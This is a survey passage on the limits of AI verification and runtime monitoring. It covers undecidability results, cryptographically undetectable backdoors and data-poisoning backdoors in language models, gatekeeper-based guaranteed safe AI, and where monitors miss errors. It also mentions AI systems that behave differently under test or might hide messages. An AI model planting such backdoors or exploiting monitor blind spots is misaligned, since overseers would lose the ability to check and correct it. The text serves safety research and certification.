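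No checker can correctly judge the safety of every system. Take any program *P* and build a system that runs *P* internally, without visible effects, and performs some forbidden action if *P* ever stops. This system is safe exactly if *P* never stops. A checker that judged every system correctly could therefore decide whether any program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches this conclusion through Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the construction to show that no algorithm can always predict whether a system will keep its goal. The system in its proof simulates a program and changes its goal if that program stops. Combining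 several checkers does not help, because the combination is itself a program.

These theorems apply to a single method that must give a correct answer for every member of an infinite family. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's theorem to general AI and concludes that nobody can decide whether such a system is aligned. This conclusion is too strong if it refers to one particular system. Under any given definition of alignment, that system is either aligned or not, and it may well be possible to prove which.

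The theorems do not apply to a fixed network with bounded inputs, because it performs a set number of operations and stops. A program could in principle run it on every possible image, and branch and bound can answer the same questions without doing so. The problem is therefore decidable, but it is hard because it is NP-complete, as described earlier.

The same holds for a language model with a limit on the length of its input. If it reads up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 10<sup>5,000</sup> possible inputs. An agent that keeps notes in files is closer to Turing's setting, but real computers have finite memory. A deterministic machine with *b* bits of memory and no outside input has 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible states, so within 2<sup>*b*</sup> steps it must either stop or start repeating. These numbers are far too large to check every case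 one by one, but that is a problem of scale, which a better method can reduce.

Restricting the type of system also helps. Melo and colleagues recommend architectures that guarantee alignment by construction and always stop after finitely many steps. But even if a system always stops, some of its properties can be undecidable when inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run another program *P* for *n* steps, and output "unsafe" if *P* has stopped by then. This program always stops, but deciding whether it ever outputs "unsafe" requires deciding whether *P* stops. A stronger restriction can guarantee a property even for infinitely many inputs, as non-negative weights do for monotonicity.

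Finally, the argument applies only to a checker that always answers yes or no. A sound verifier that may return "unknown" is consistent with all of these theorems. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any verifier must either fail to certify some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. Certifiers can tolerate the first failure, which is ordinary incompleteness.

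Sensor failures and changing conditions are among the good reasons to continue oversight during operation. Li and colleagues infer from their theorem that this oversight is necessary, but the theorem does not show that for a system that already has a proof.

### Flaws that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well in the bank's tests but contains a backdoor. Anyone with the company's secret key can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount.

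"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can add a backdoor to any classifier so that people who can only run the model will not find it. Finding even one input on which the original and altered models differ would require breaking a digital signature scheme.

Inspecting the weights may not help either. For two simple types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test can distinguish an honestly trained model from one with a backdoor, even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. One type applies fixed random waves to the input (random Fourier features) and trains only what comes after them. The other is a ReLU network with a single hidden layer of random weights. To plant the backdoor, the supplier follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers.

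This stronger result depends on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding a hidden cluster in a large random network of connections. Cryptographers have good reasons for such assumptions but have not proved them. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether the result extends to other popular training methods, so their result does not establish that today's deep networks can hide backdoors this well.

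"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes its result as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. A backdoored model can have an adversarial example beside every input and still be indistinguishable from an honest, robust model. A sound verifier never certifies the backdoored model against changes as large as the backdoor needs. If it could quickly certify the honest model against the same changes, its answers would distinguish the two models, which the theorem rules out. Fast, sound verifiers must therefore almost always fail to certify the honest model too.

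If a verifier proves that no change below a certain size alters the decision on an application, then no backdoor can alter it with a change that small, whoever trained the model. The exception is a backdoor that exploits rounding, like those of Szász and colleagues. A proof about the finished weights can therefore rule out hidden behaviour that tests would miss, but only around the inputs it covers.

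The bank has other defences, each with a gap:

- It can supply the random numbers itself and require cryptographic evidence that the company ran the training correctly. This works if the bank is buying computing power, but not if it depends on the company's expertise to design the training.
- It can train the model a little further, although the signature-based backdoors can survive this.
- It can add noise to each application and take a vote, as in randomized smoothing. It then needs to know how large the hidden change can be, and a supplier who knows about the noise can prepare for it.

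Attackers who can only corrupt training data are in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The model has to learn the secret trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together for a learnable rule, and both stayed at chance for a hard one.

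The defender in this theorem already has examples of the trigger. An assessor examining an apparently normal model has none, so the result is more useful after an incident than before certification. Assessors also have a reason to find out who controlled the weights and random numbers, because Kaneko's theorem does not cover a supplier who could tamper with them.

### How far language models exceed current verifiers

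Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a language model with a few billion parameters is much too large for verifiers to be useful. A model with 100 billion parameters is more than 700 times as large as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition.

The gap is much wider for transformers, the type of network used in language models. Even the winning tool had trouble verifying the competition's vision transformers, which had less than a millionth as many parameters as a language model. Randomized smoothing has produced certificates for larger transformers, but these are only statistical.

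Scale is the least firm of the four limits, because verifiers have become far faster since 2017, as the results for the collision-avoidance networks showed. But even a verifier fast enough for a chatbot would need a specification. This might be that rewording a question never changes the answer. If 20 words in a question each have five synonyms, the question has 6<sup>20</sup>, or almost 4 million billion, versions. A good verifier might cover them all at once, but nobody can define which of them have the same meaning. Properties that are easy to state tend to be of little use. Hatfield-Dodds mentions the property that a model's token probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which a softmax layer guarantees anyway.

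Some advocates of proof accept this limit. Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody can reason about the weights of large models. Ammann's approach checks the model's proposed actions instead of its weights.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for systems that combine three parts:

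- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, for example by capping the probability of a given harm.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the output meets the specification according to the world model.

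A powerful AI can then be a black box. The AI submits a plan with a proof, and a much simpler program, often called a gatekeeper, checks the proof before the plan is carried out. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed extending such proofs down to the hardware. Its examples, as summarised by Dalrymple and colleagues, include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

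Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how rigorous they are. The options for a world model range from having none, through black-box simulators, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. On their eleven-level scale for verifiers, standard test suites are at level 2 and automated red-teaming is at level 4. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has not yet covered.

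Their main argument for the effort is that testing cannot rule out failures in untested situations, especially if an AI behaves differently when it detects a test. They compare AI today with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. But civil engineers still don't prove that a bridge will stand, so the comparison supports better theory and safety margins more than it supports formal proof.

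The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. With ε = 10<sup>−6</sup>, the formula guarantees only a 96.5% probability of a safe hour. To reach the aviation target of 10<sup>−9</sup> failures per hour, ε would have to be below 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Nobody could establish such a figure by observation, for the reasons Littlewood and Strigini gave about testing. At this level of reliability, the world model has to be justified by physics or very cautious assumptions.

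### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and never to physical things. NASA engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

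Biology is harder still. Dickson assumes that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would take a physical simulation of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a correct proof about a DNA synthesiser, its owner would still have to establish that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring. Hatfield-Dodds adds that the framework mostly shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate.

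Ammann replies that a world model does not need to be exact as long as it errs on the side of caution. A model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows everything that can happen, and probably much that cannot.

This answers the demand for perfect simulation, but the added caution can make a system impractical. A car's world model might allow a pedestrian to run in any direction at up to 10 metres per second. If the car needs two seconds to stop, it has to assume that anyone within 20 metres of its path might end up in front of it. The proof would be sound, but the car would hardly move in a city. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's essay, doubts that anyone can build approximations that are both sound and useful. That doubt seems justified for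 crowded streets, but a warehouse or a power grid leaves much more room for caution.

The argument about DNA involves a similar trade-off. Ammann suggests checking only whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This is much easier than simulating a body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. Entering a cell is also only one of several routes to harm, and the check is sound only if someone has listed them all. Omohundro, also commenting on the essay, would let the machine make only sequences on a list that a biosafety board has approved. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine keeps to such a list, but the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

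Some of the criticism is misdirected. Dickson describes the advocates as hoping for failure rates of 0%, but Martinez Suñe objects that the advocates' specifications can allow a small probability of harm. A guarantee holds only while the world model is right. A monitor can check whether it still is, so monitoring is useful even for a system that has a guarantee, though Hatfield-Dodds considers it pointless.

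Ammann also concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, but rather areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains. The remaining disagreement is about importance. Ammann wants to contain AI systems that may be able to manipulate people, and one commenter asked how anybody could write a cautious model of human psychology. Part of Ammann's answer is to require a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or withhold it, which leaves no room for a hidden message. This is clever, but few practical tasks have exactly one right answer.

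### When AI writes the proofs

Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems but not to help model the world any time soon. AI has since become very good at proofs. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates a problem from ordinary language into the formal language Lean and develops a proof. It has solved some open research problems in about a day each. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that in August 2026 an OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and supplied a Lean certificate for each.

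Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because the proof fails Lean's check if the AI makes a mistake. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, the language's chief architect, explains that Lean relies on a small trusted core and that other programs can check its proofs independently.

The check covers the theorem as written, which may not be what people meant. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI could supply a correct proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. When a system such as AxiomProver translates the problem into Lean, a person still has to compare the translation with the original.

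The largest project to build on these abilities that bears directly on AI safety is probably Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million from ARIA, a British government research agency. It first aimed to show that powerful AI could work behind gatekeepers. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for this purpose because general models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software. Ammann expects trust to come to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions that people still have to review.

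Its first applications are in cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. In a funding call that closed in July 2026, described on its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA asked which security-critical systems teams can now verify, and offered separate funding for adversarial evaluation. A US defence programme called HACMS is a good precedent. Its verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. That work took a great deal of expert labour, which AI can reduce.

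Ordinary software is also easier to specify. When an AI translates an old program into a safer programming language, the old program largely defines what the new one must do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest going further by replacing some neural networks with conventional programs that AI has written and proved correct. Such a program would still lack a specification for recognising pedestrians.

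Better provers will not make every property of a network easy to prove. A counterexample is always quick to check, but a proof that none exists may have to be extremely long. If every true property had a short proof, there would also be a short proof that a 3-SAT formula has no solution whenever it has none, which complexity theorists doubt. AI can find short proofs where they exist, and they may exist for many networks that matter in practice.

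Ammann's thesis also supports using certificates that are hard to find but easier to check. A Lyapunov function, for example, assigns an energy-like number to each state of a controlled system. If the number falls at every step until the system reaches a safe resting state, the system must settle there. An AI can search for the function, and the checker only has to examine one step from each state instead of every possible future. With a neural controller, checking that step is still a network verification problem, so the controller has to be small.

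*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn a predictive model of its environment along with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse, and should measure the error that the simplification introduces. The paper is more a research agenda than a finished method. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning and later updates. High average accuracy is particularly weak evidence of safety when an AI searches the model for good plans. If the model wrongly predicts that a dangerous shortcut is safe, the search may select that shortcut, and a verifier using the same model would approve it.

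## Which properties can be checked while a system runs?

A monitor can check a property while a system runs if a finite period of behaviour can show whether it holds, and if the monitor can observe the facts the property refers to. Logicians have worked out which properties meet the first condition. Properties of learned systems often fail the second. For example, nothing on board a car records whether the object ahead really is a pedestrian.

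### What a finite beginning can settle

Runtime verification, the field that studies monitors for precisely stated properties, treats a run of a system as a sequence of events that may go on forever. At any moment the monitor has received only a finite beginning of the run, and it gives one of three verdicts:

- "satisfied", if every possible continuation satisfies the property
- "violated", if every possible continuation violates it
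- "not yet known", if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it

The first two verdicts are permanent, as Bollig proves in *Runtime Verification* (2026). Later events only rule out possible continuations, so whatever was true of all the continuations stays true of those that remain.

A monitor's verdict can stay "not yet known" forever, so engineers want to know beforehand whether a definite verdict is possible. Pnueli and Zaks gave the standard definition in 2006: a property is monitorable after a given beginning of a run if some finite continuation would permanently settle whether the run satisfies it.

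The requirement that an aircraft never descend below 300 metres is monitorable because, as long as the aircraft has complied so far, a descent to 290 metres would prove a violation. The monitor can report a violation but can never report "satisfied", because an aircraft that has stayed above 300 metres for ten hours might descend below that height in the next second.

Suppose a server must eventually answer every request. If a request has waited an hour, the server may still answer it a minute later, so the wait does not violate the property. Even if the server has answered every request so far, it may never answer the next one, so we cannot yet conclude that the property holds. This is true however long we watch the server, so no finite observation can settle whether it satisfies the property.

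A monitor can detect when a system misses a deadline, but not when it fails to do something "eventually". If a server must answer every request within five seconds, a monitor with a clock can detect a violation as soon as that time passes without an answer, and no later answer can undo it. Engineers who want a monitor should therefore write deadlines instead of "eventually". Somebody has to justify the five seconds, though, because an answer after six seconds would satisfy "eventually" but miss the deadline.

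### Safety and co-safety

The floor and the deadline are both safety properties. Every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy it. Every run that satisfies a co-safety property has a finite beginning that guarantees the property will hold however the run continues. One co-safety property is "the aircraft eventually reaches 10,000 metres", which a monitor can confirm but never refute.

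Safety properties are monitorable however a run begins. If some continuation of the run would violate the property, then by definition a finite part of that continuation makes the violation certain. If no continuation would violate it, the property is already certain to hold. The same argument, with violation and satisfaction swapped, shows that co-safety properties are monitorable too.

Some monitorable properties belong to neither class. One of Bollig's examples has the form "either the alarm sounds at some point, or the pressure stays normal forever". The monitor can confirm this property as soon as the alarm sounds. Without an alarm, it can never confirm the property, even if the pressure stays normal, and it can never refute the property, even if the pressure becomes abnormal, because the alarm may still sound.

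The beginning of a run is called "ugly" if no finite continuation could settle the property, at which point engineers may as well switch the monitor off. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) points out that an undecided beginning need not be ugly. For example, if a train's doors must stay shut until it stops, the property is undecided while the train moves with its doors shut, but stopping would satisfy it and opening the doors first would violate it.

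### Asking less of the monitor

Researchers disagree about which properties to call monitorable, mainly because they expect different things of a monitor. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto et al.) arranges these expectations in a hierarchy. Each row of the table requires less of the monitor than the row above, so more properties count as monitorable.

| What the monitor must do | Example of a property that allows it |
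|---|---|
| Complete: reach the right verdict on every run | Only trivial properties, such as "anything may happen" |
| Partially complete: detect every violation, or detect every satisfaction | "The aircraft never descends below the floor" |
| Persistently informative: still be able to reach a verdict, whatever has happened so far | "No failure ever occurs, and success comes eventually" |
| Informative: reach a verdict on at least one run | "Success comes before any failure, or the system recovers again and again forever" |
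| Sound: never give a wrong verdict | "The server eventually answers every request" |

The top row is nearly empty because Aceto and colleagues allow a run to stop at any moment. A complete monitor would have to give the right verdict even for a run that stops before its first event. Verdicts are permanent, so it would have to give that same verdict for every run. If runs never stop, a few more properties belong in that row, such as "the second event is a success". The bottom row includes every property because a monitor that never reaches a verdict cannot give a wrong one.

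Pnueli and Zaks define monitorability only for one given beginning of a run, so their definition fits two of the rows. The monitor is persistently informative if the property has to be monitorable after every beginning, and informative if one beginning is enough. Later authors mostly use the stricter reading, although *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* suggests that Pnueli and Zaks meant the weaker one.

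A supplier can truthfully call a property monitorable even when the monitor misses a whole class of violations. In the third row, for example, the monitor detects every failure but raises no alarm if success never comes. An assessor should therefore ask which violations the monitor is certain to detect.

Some tools also give provisional verdicts, such as "currently violated" while a request is waiting, so that every property has a verdict at every moment. These may help an operator, who might want to know that a request has waited for an hour. But a provisional verdict can change with the next event, so it guarantees nothing about the whole run.

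### Hidden and corrupted events

Monitors often receive only some of the events in a system. A verdict must then hold for every run that fits what the monitor has received, so engineers need a model of the runs that the system can produce. Bollig gives several small examples in which an error is invisible:

- A visible signal always follows two steps after the error and never appears without one. The monitor detects every error within two steps.
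- The signal always follows the error, but the delay has no upper limit. The monitor detects every error eventually, though perhaps too late.
- The error changes nothing visible. No monitor can detect it.

A model of the system can also let a monitor reach new verdicts. Suppose the model says that the system will either recover or fail, exactly once, and that neither event can happen afterwards. Once the system recovers, a monitor can confirm that no failure will ever occur. Without a model, it could never confirm this. The verdict is only as reliable as the model. For models with finitely many states, an algorithm can decide in advance whether a property is monitorable. With exact timing, many questions about what an observer can know become undecidable.

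Messages to a monitor can also get lost, arrive out of order or become corrupted. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, call a property immune to such a fault if the fault never changes the monitor's verdict. They found that monitors can check many of the most common properties over unreliable channels. The altitude floor is not immune to corruption, because one false reading of 290 metres causes a permanent false alarm.

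When a monitor checks deadlines, its verdict can depend on the order in which messages arrive. If an answer arrives before its request, the request seems to have gone unanswered. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) stresses that such disorder can change verdicts even when nothing has failed. For late and missing messages, *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a logic with a third truth value for what is still unknown, so the monitor does not reach a verdict that a late message could overturn.

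A monitor can compensate for corrupted readings by counting how often an event is reported, provided the number of corrupted readings has a known limit. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, prove that if at most *l* readings are corrupted, *k* + *l* readings of an event guarantee that it happened at least *k* times, and that no weaker test gives this guarantee. With up to two corrupted readings, a monitor needs three readings below 300 metres to be certain that the aircraft went below the floor at least once, so a real descent that lasts only two readings causes no alarm.

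Two unreliable channels together can provide more information than either alone. Suppose one channel may swap two neighbouring altitude readings, another may corrupt one reading, and both deliver 310, 320, 330. Ferguson and colleagues' result implies that the first two readings are right. If the first channel had swapped two of these three readings, the second channel's message would be wrong in two positions, but that channel can corrupt only one. The third reading remains uncertain because the first channel may have swapped it with a fourth that has not yet arrived.

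### Several runs, and comparisons between runs

Some properties cannot be checked from a single run because they concern what else the system could have done. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) gives the example of a server that must never reach a state from which it could either receive a query or close the connection. Because a run can begin with only one of these events, showing that the starting state violates the property takes two runs from that state, one beginning with a query and the other with the connection closing.

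Observing more runs does not always help a monitor detect a violation. Suppose that after receiving a query, a server must not be able both to service it and to allocate memory. One run may show a query followed by service, and another a query followed by memory allocation. But the two queries may have left the server in different internal states, each of which allows only one of the actions. The runs prove a violation only if a query always leads to the same state. Where enough of the system's behaviour is predictable in this way, Achilleos and colleagues can calculate how many runs a monitor needs from the formula that expresses the property.

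Hyperproperties compare runs with one another. A bank might require that two loan applications which differ only in the applicant's name get the same decision. Local robustness is similar because it compares the output for an image with the output for an altered copy. Only a pair of runs can violate either property, so the monitor has to store earlier runs and compare them. It can find a violation this way but cannot show that none exists. For robustness, the proofs in earlier sections show this.

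*Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) compares a single central monitor with local monitors that exchange messages.

Secrecy is harder to monitor. It requires that for every run containing a secret event, the system could also produce a run that looks the same from outside but does not contain the event. If a monitor has recorded no matching run, the property is not refuted, because one may still occur later. A finite number of matching runs also cannot confirm that every run with a secret event has a match. Engineers need a model of the system to determine whether the property holds.

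### When the basic facts are hidden

All of this theory starts from basic facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the altitude is below 300 metres" or "the server has sent an answer". The system can record these facts directly, even if messages may hide or distort them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, point out that perception has no such record. A detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, or get its class or size wrong, and during operation there is no true description of the scene to compare its output with.

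"The detector never misses a pedestrian" is a safety property because a single miss violates it permanently, so it is monitorable in theory. But if the monitor receives only the detector's output, it gets the same message, "no pedestrian", whether the street is empty or the detector missed someone. This is Bollig's third case, in which the error has no visible effect.

Engineers could add a second network to check whether a pedestrian is present, but that network can be wrong too. If they had one that always recognised pedestrians, they would use it as the detector. Monitors for language models have the same problem. *SoK* (2026) describes TemporalGuard, a tool that translates the messages in a conversation into true-or-false statements and checks rules about their order. The tool can check the order exactly, but its verdict can still be wrong if it mistranslates a message.

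A hidden fact can affect a monitor's verdict only through something visible, so engineers have three options. They can check for the visible consequences a correct output would have, compare the output with another measurement of the same scene, or use past cases with known answers to estimate how likely an error is.

### Checking consequences

Correct outputs must be physically possible and consistent over time. At ten images per second, a person running at ten metres per second moves one metre between images. If a reported pedestrian moves five metres from one image to the next, or disappears from an open road, the detector has made a mistake in at least one of the images.

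If a detector's outputs break a consistency rule that correct detection would always satisfy, the detector has made an error. Satisfying the rule doesn't prove that the outputs are correct, because a detector that misses the same pedestrian in every image is also consistent.

Checks over time detect an error only after a delay. Cheng and colleagues stress this delay, during which the car keeps moving. If the monitor needs five images, or about half a second, to confirm an error, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 7 metres before the alarm.

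### Comparing sources

A camera and a laser scanner (lidar) can check each other. If they disagree about an obstacle, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. With three sources and at most one fault, the two that agree must be right. In general, a majority vote among 2*k* + 1 sources tolerates *k* faults.

The modules in real perception systems do different jobs and feed into one another. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) represents the modules, their outputs and the consistency tests between them as a graph. One of its algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the test results. The paper also derives how many simultaneous faults the tests can identify unambiguously. In simulations with Baidu's driving software, the monitors typically took less than five milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios they gave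 enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

The smallest explanation, the one with the fewest faulty sensors, can be wrong. If fog makes the camera and the lidar miss an obstacle that the radar detects, the smallest explanation is that the radar is faulty. If all three miss it, there is no disagreement to reveal the fault. The guarantee therefore depends on a limit on how many sources fail together, and agreement between the sources cannot establish that limit.

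### Estimating the chance of error

Even when the correct answer is unavailable during operation, it may be available beforehand for a sample of cases. Conformal prediction, described earlier, uses such a sample. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies it to a network that predicts a robot's position ten steps ahead, with a 5% chance of failure.

In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to the basic facts in a specification. A pretrained network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and similar scenes usually get similar lists. The engineer supplies reference images of a situation, and the monitor treats the situation as present when the distance to the nearest reference is below a threshold. In one example, a robot's gripper must stay empty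 and the threshold is 0.409. Over four images, the distance from the "empty gripper" references rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the monitor correctly reports a violation at the fourth image, where the robot has grasped an object.

The threshold comes from labelled runs, and engineers can set it to favour either kind of error. In a simulated navigation task, a threshold chosen by conformal prediction raised the share of goal arrivals that the monitor detected from 83% to 93%, but lowered the share of reported arrivals that were real from 87% to 79%. On five recordings of real robots, the monitor's output matched the correct labels 94% of the time on average, compared with 57% for a general vision-language model. The monitor performed worst where the network represented different stages of a task similarly.

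Even a small error rate is a problem when verdicts are permanent. If each image had an independent 1% chance of a false violation, a monitor for an "always" property would have a 63% chance of a false alarm within 100 images, or ten seconds at ten images a second. Errors in neighbouring images tend to occur together, which lowers this figure, but a long enough run will still produce a false alarm. Engineers can require several sightings before an alarm, as with corrupted messages. However, Ferguson and colleagues' guarantee needs a fixed limit on the number of errors, which a learned detector doesn't have. Engineers can also specify an acceptable rate of errors over a period. *SoK* notes that ordinary true-or-false temporal logic has no built-in way to express such rates, so the monitor needs a language that supports counting.

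## How well do monitors catch a neural network's mistakes?

Today's monitors catch most of a network's mistakes only if they also reject many of its correct outputs. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tests monitors on a lidar system that detects road users. When set to catch 90% of the frames in which the system missed a road user, the best monitor also raised an alarm on 64% of the other frames. Monitors do better at recognising images that are nothing like the training data, but such images do not always lead to mistakes, and networks also make mistakes on familiar images.

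### Undetected errors and lost availability

Suppose a network produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a monitor catches 90% of the wrong outputs but also flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Correct outputs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The monitor reduces the undetected error rate from 2% to 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000. The system also loses 490 correct outputs, or 4.9% of all outputs, and 73% of the alarms are false.

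Any claim about monitorability needs at least two numbers, the undetected error rate and the lost availability, because either means little alone. A monitor would have no undetected errors if it always raised an alarm, and would lose no availability if it never raised one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) report both numbers in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, as "residual hazard" and "availability cost".

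A monitor's detection and false alarm rates aren't enough to predict how many mistakes it will miss or how many false alarms it will raise, because those counts also depend on how often the network errs. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of correct outputs. If the network made only 20 mistakes in 10,000 outputs, the monitor would catch 18, miss two and raise 499 false alarms.

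Both numbers are averages, so the test inputs have to represent the whole operational design domain. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 outputs are for inputs recorded in fog, and all 20 undetected errors are among them. The undetected error rate is then 4% in fog and zero everywhere else, so a test only in clear weather would find no undetected errors. The sample sizes from the section on statistics apply here too, even if the monitor misses no errors in the test.

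Most monitors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. To avoid depending on one threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. The AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but it does not determine either of the two numbers that a certifier needs.

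*Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) shows how many false alarms a benchmark AUC can hide in surveillance video. The study set each detector to catch 90% of abnormal frames, at ten frames a second. When the training and test videos came from the same dataset, the median was 26,406 false alarms an hour, about 73% of all frames. When they came from different datasets, it was 32,456, or 90%, no better than raising alarms at random. An operator could merge neighbouring frames into one alarm, but the alarm would still be on for most of the day.

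### Confidence and calibration

The simplest monitor uses the softmax probabilities that a classifier already computes. If a network gives three classes scores of 5, 2 and 1, softmax turns them into probabilities of about 94%, 5% and 2%. The monitor takes the largest probability as the network's confidence and raises an alarm if it is below a threshold. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) made this the standard baseline for later methods. It also warned that this probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence, because networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers.

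A network is calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Engineers can improve calibration by dividing all the scores by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, the 94% in the example falls to 74%.

Good calibration does not guarantee a good monitor. If a network is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no information about which answers are wrong. A badly calibrated network might report 99.9% for every right answer and 99% for every wrong one, and a threshold between the two values would catch every mistake. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that, in practice, calibration results do not reliably predict how well a confidence score detects errors.

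Confidence monitors have a more basic weakness in object detection, because when a detector misses a pedestrian completely, there may be no output to score. Yatbaz and colleagues used the highest score in each frame and got an AUROC of 43.6%, which is worse than guessing. They think this is because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high score.

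### Disagreement between models

An ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The monitor raises an alarm when their answers differ. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

If five networks each erred independently on 2% of images, all five would be wrong on the same image about three times in a billion. But networks trained on the same data are far from independent and tend to err on the same images. In older tests, the gains over softmax confidence were modest. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists a broad comparison of AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with softmax confidence at 72.6%, dropout at 73.5% and ensembles at 72.8%. In a test that mixed small photographs with pictures of house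 numbers, an ensemble reached 93.3% and softmax 90.6%. An ensemble of five also needs five times as much computation as a single network.

Networks trained in different ways may share fewer mistakes. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) paired an object detector with DINO, a general vision network trained on images without labels. Their monitor converts each network's internal features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. They trained it on images labelled by whether the detector had missed a person, so that a large angle indicates a likely miss.

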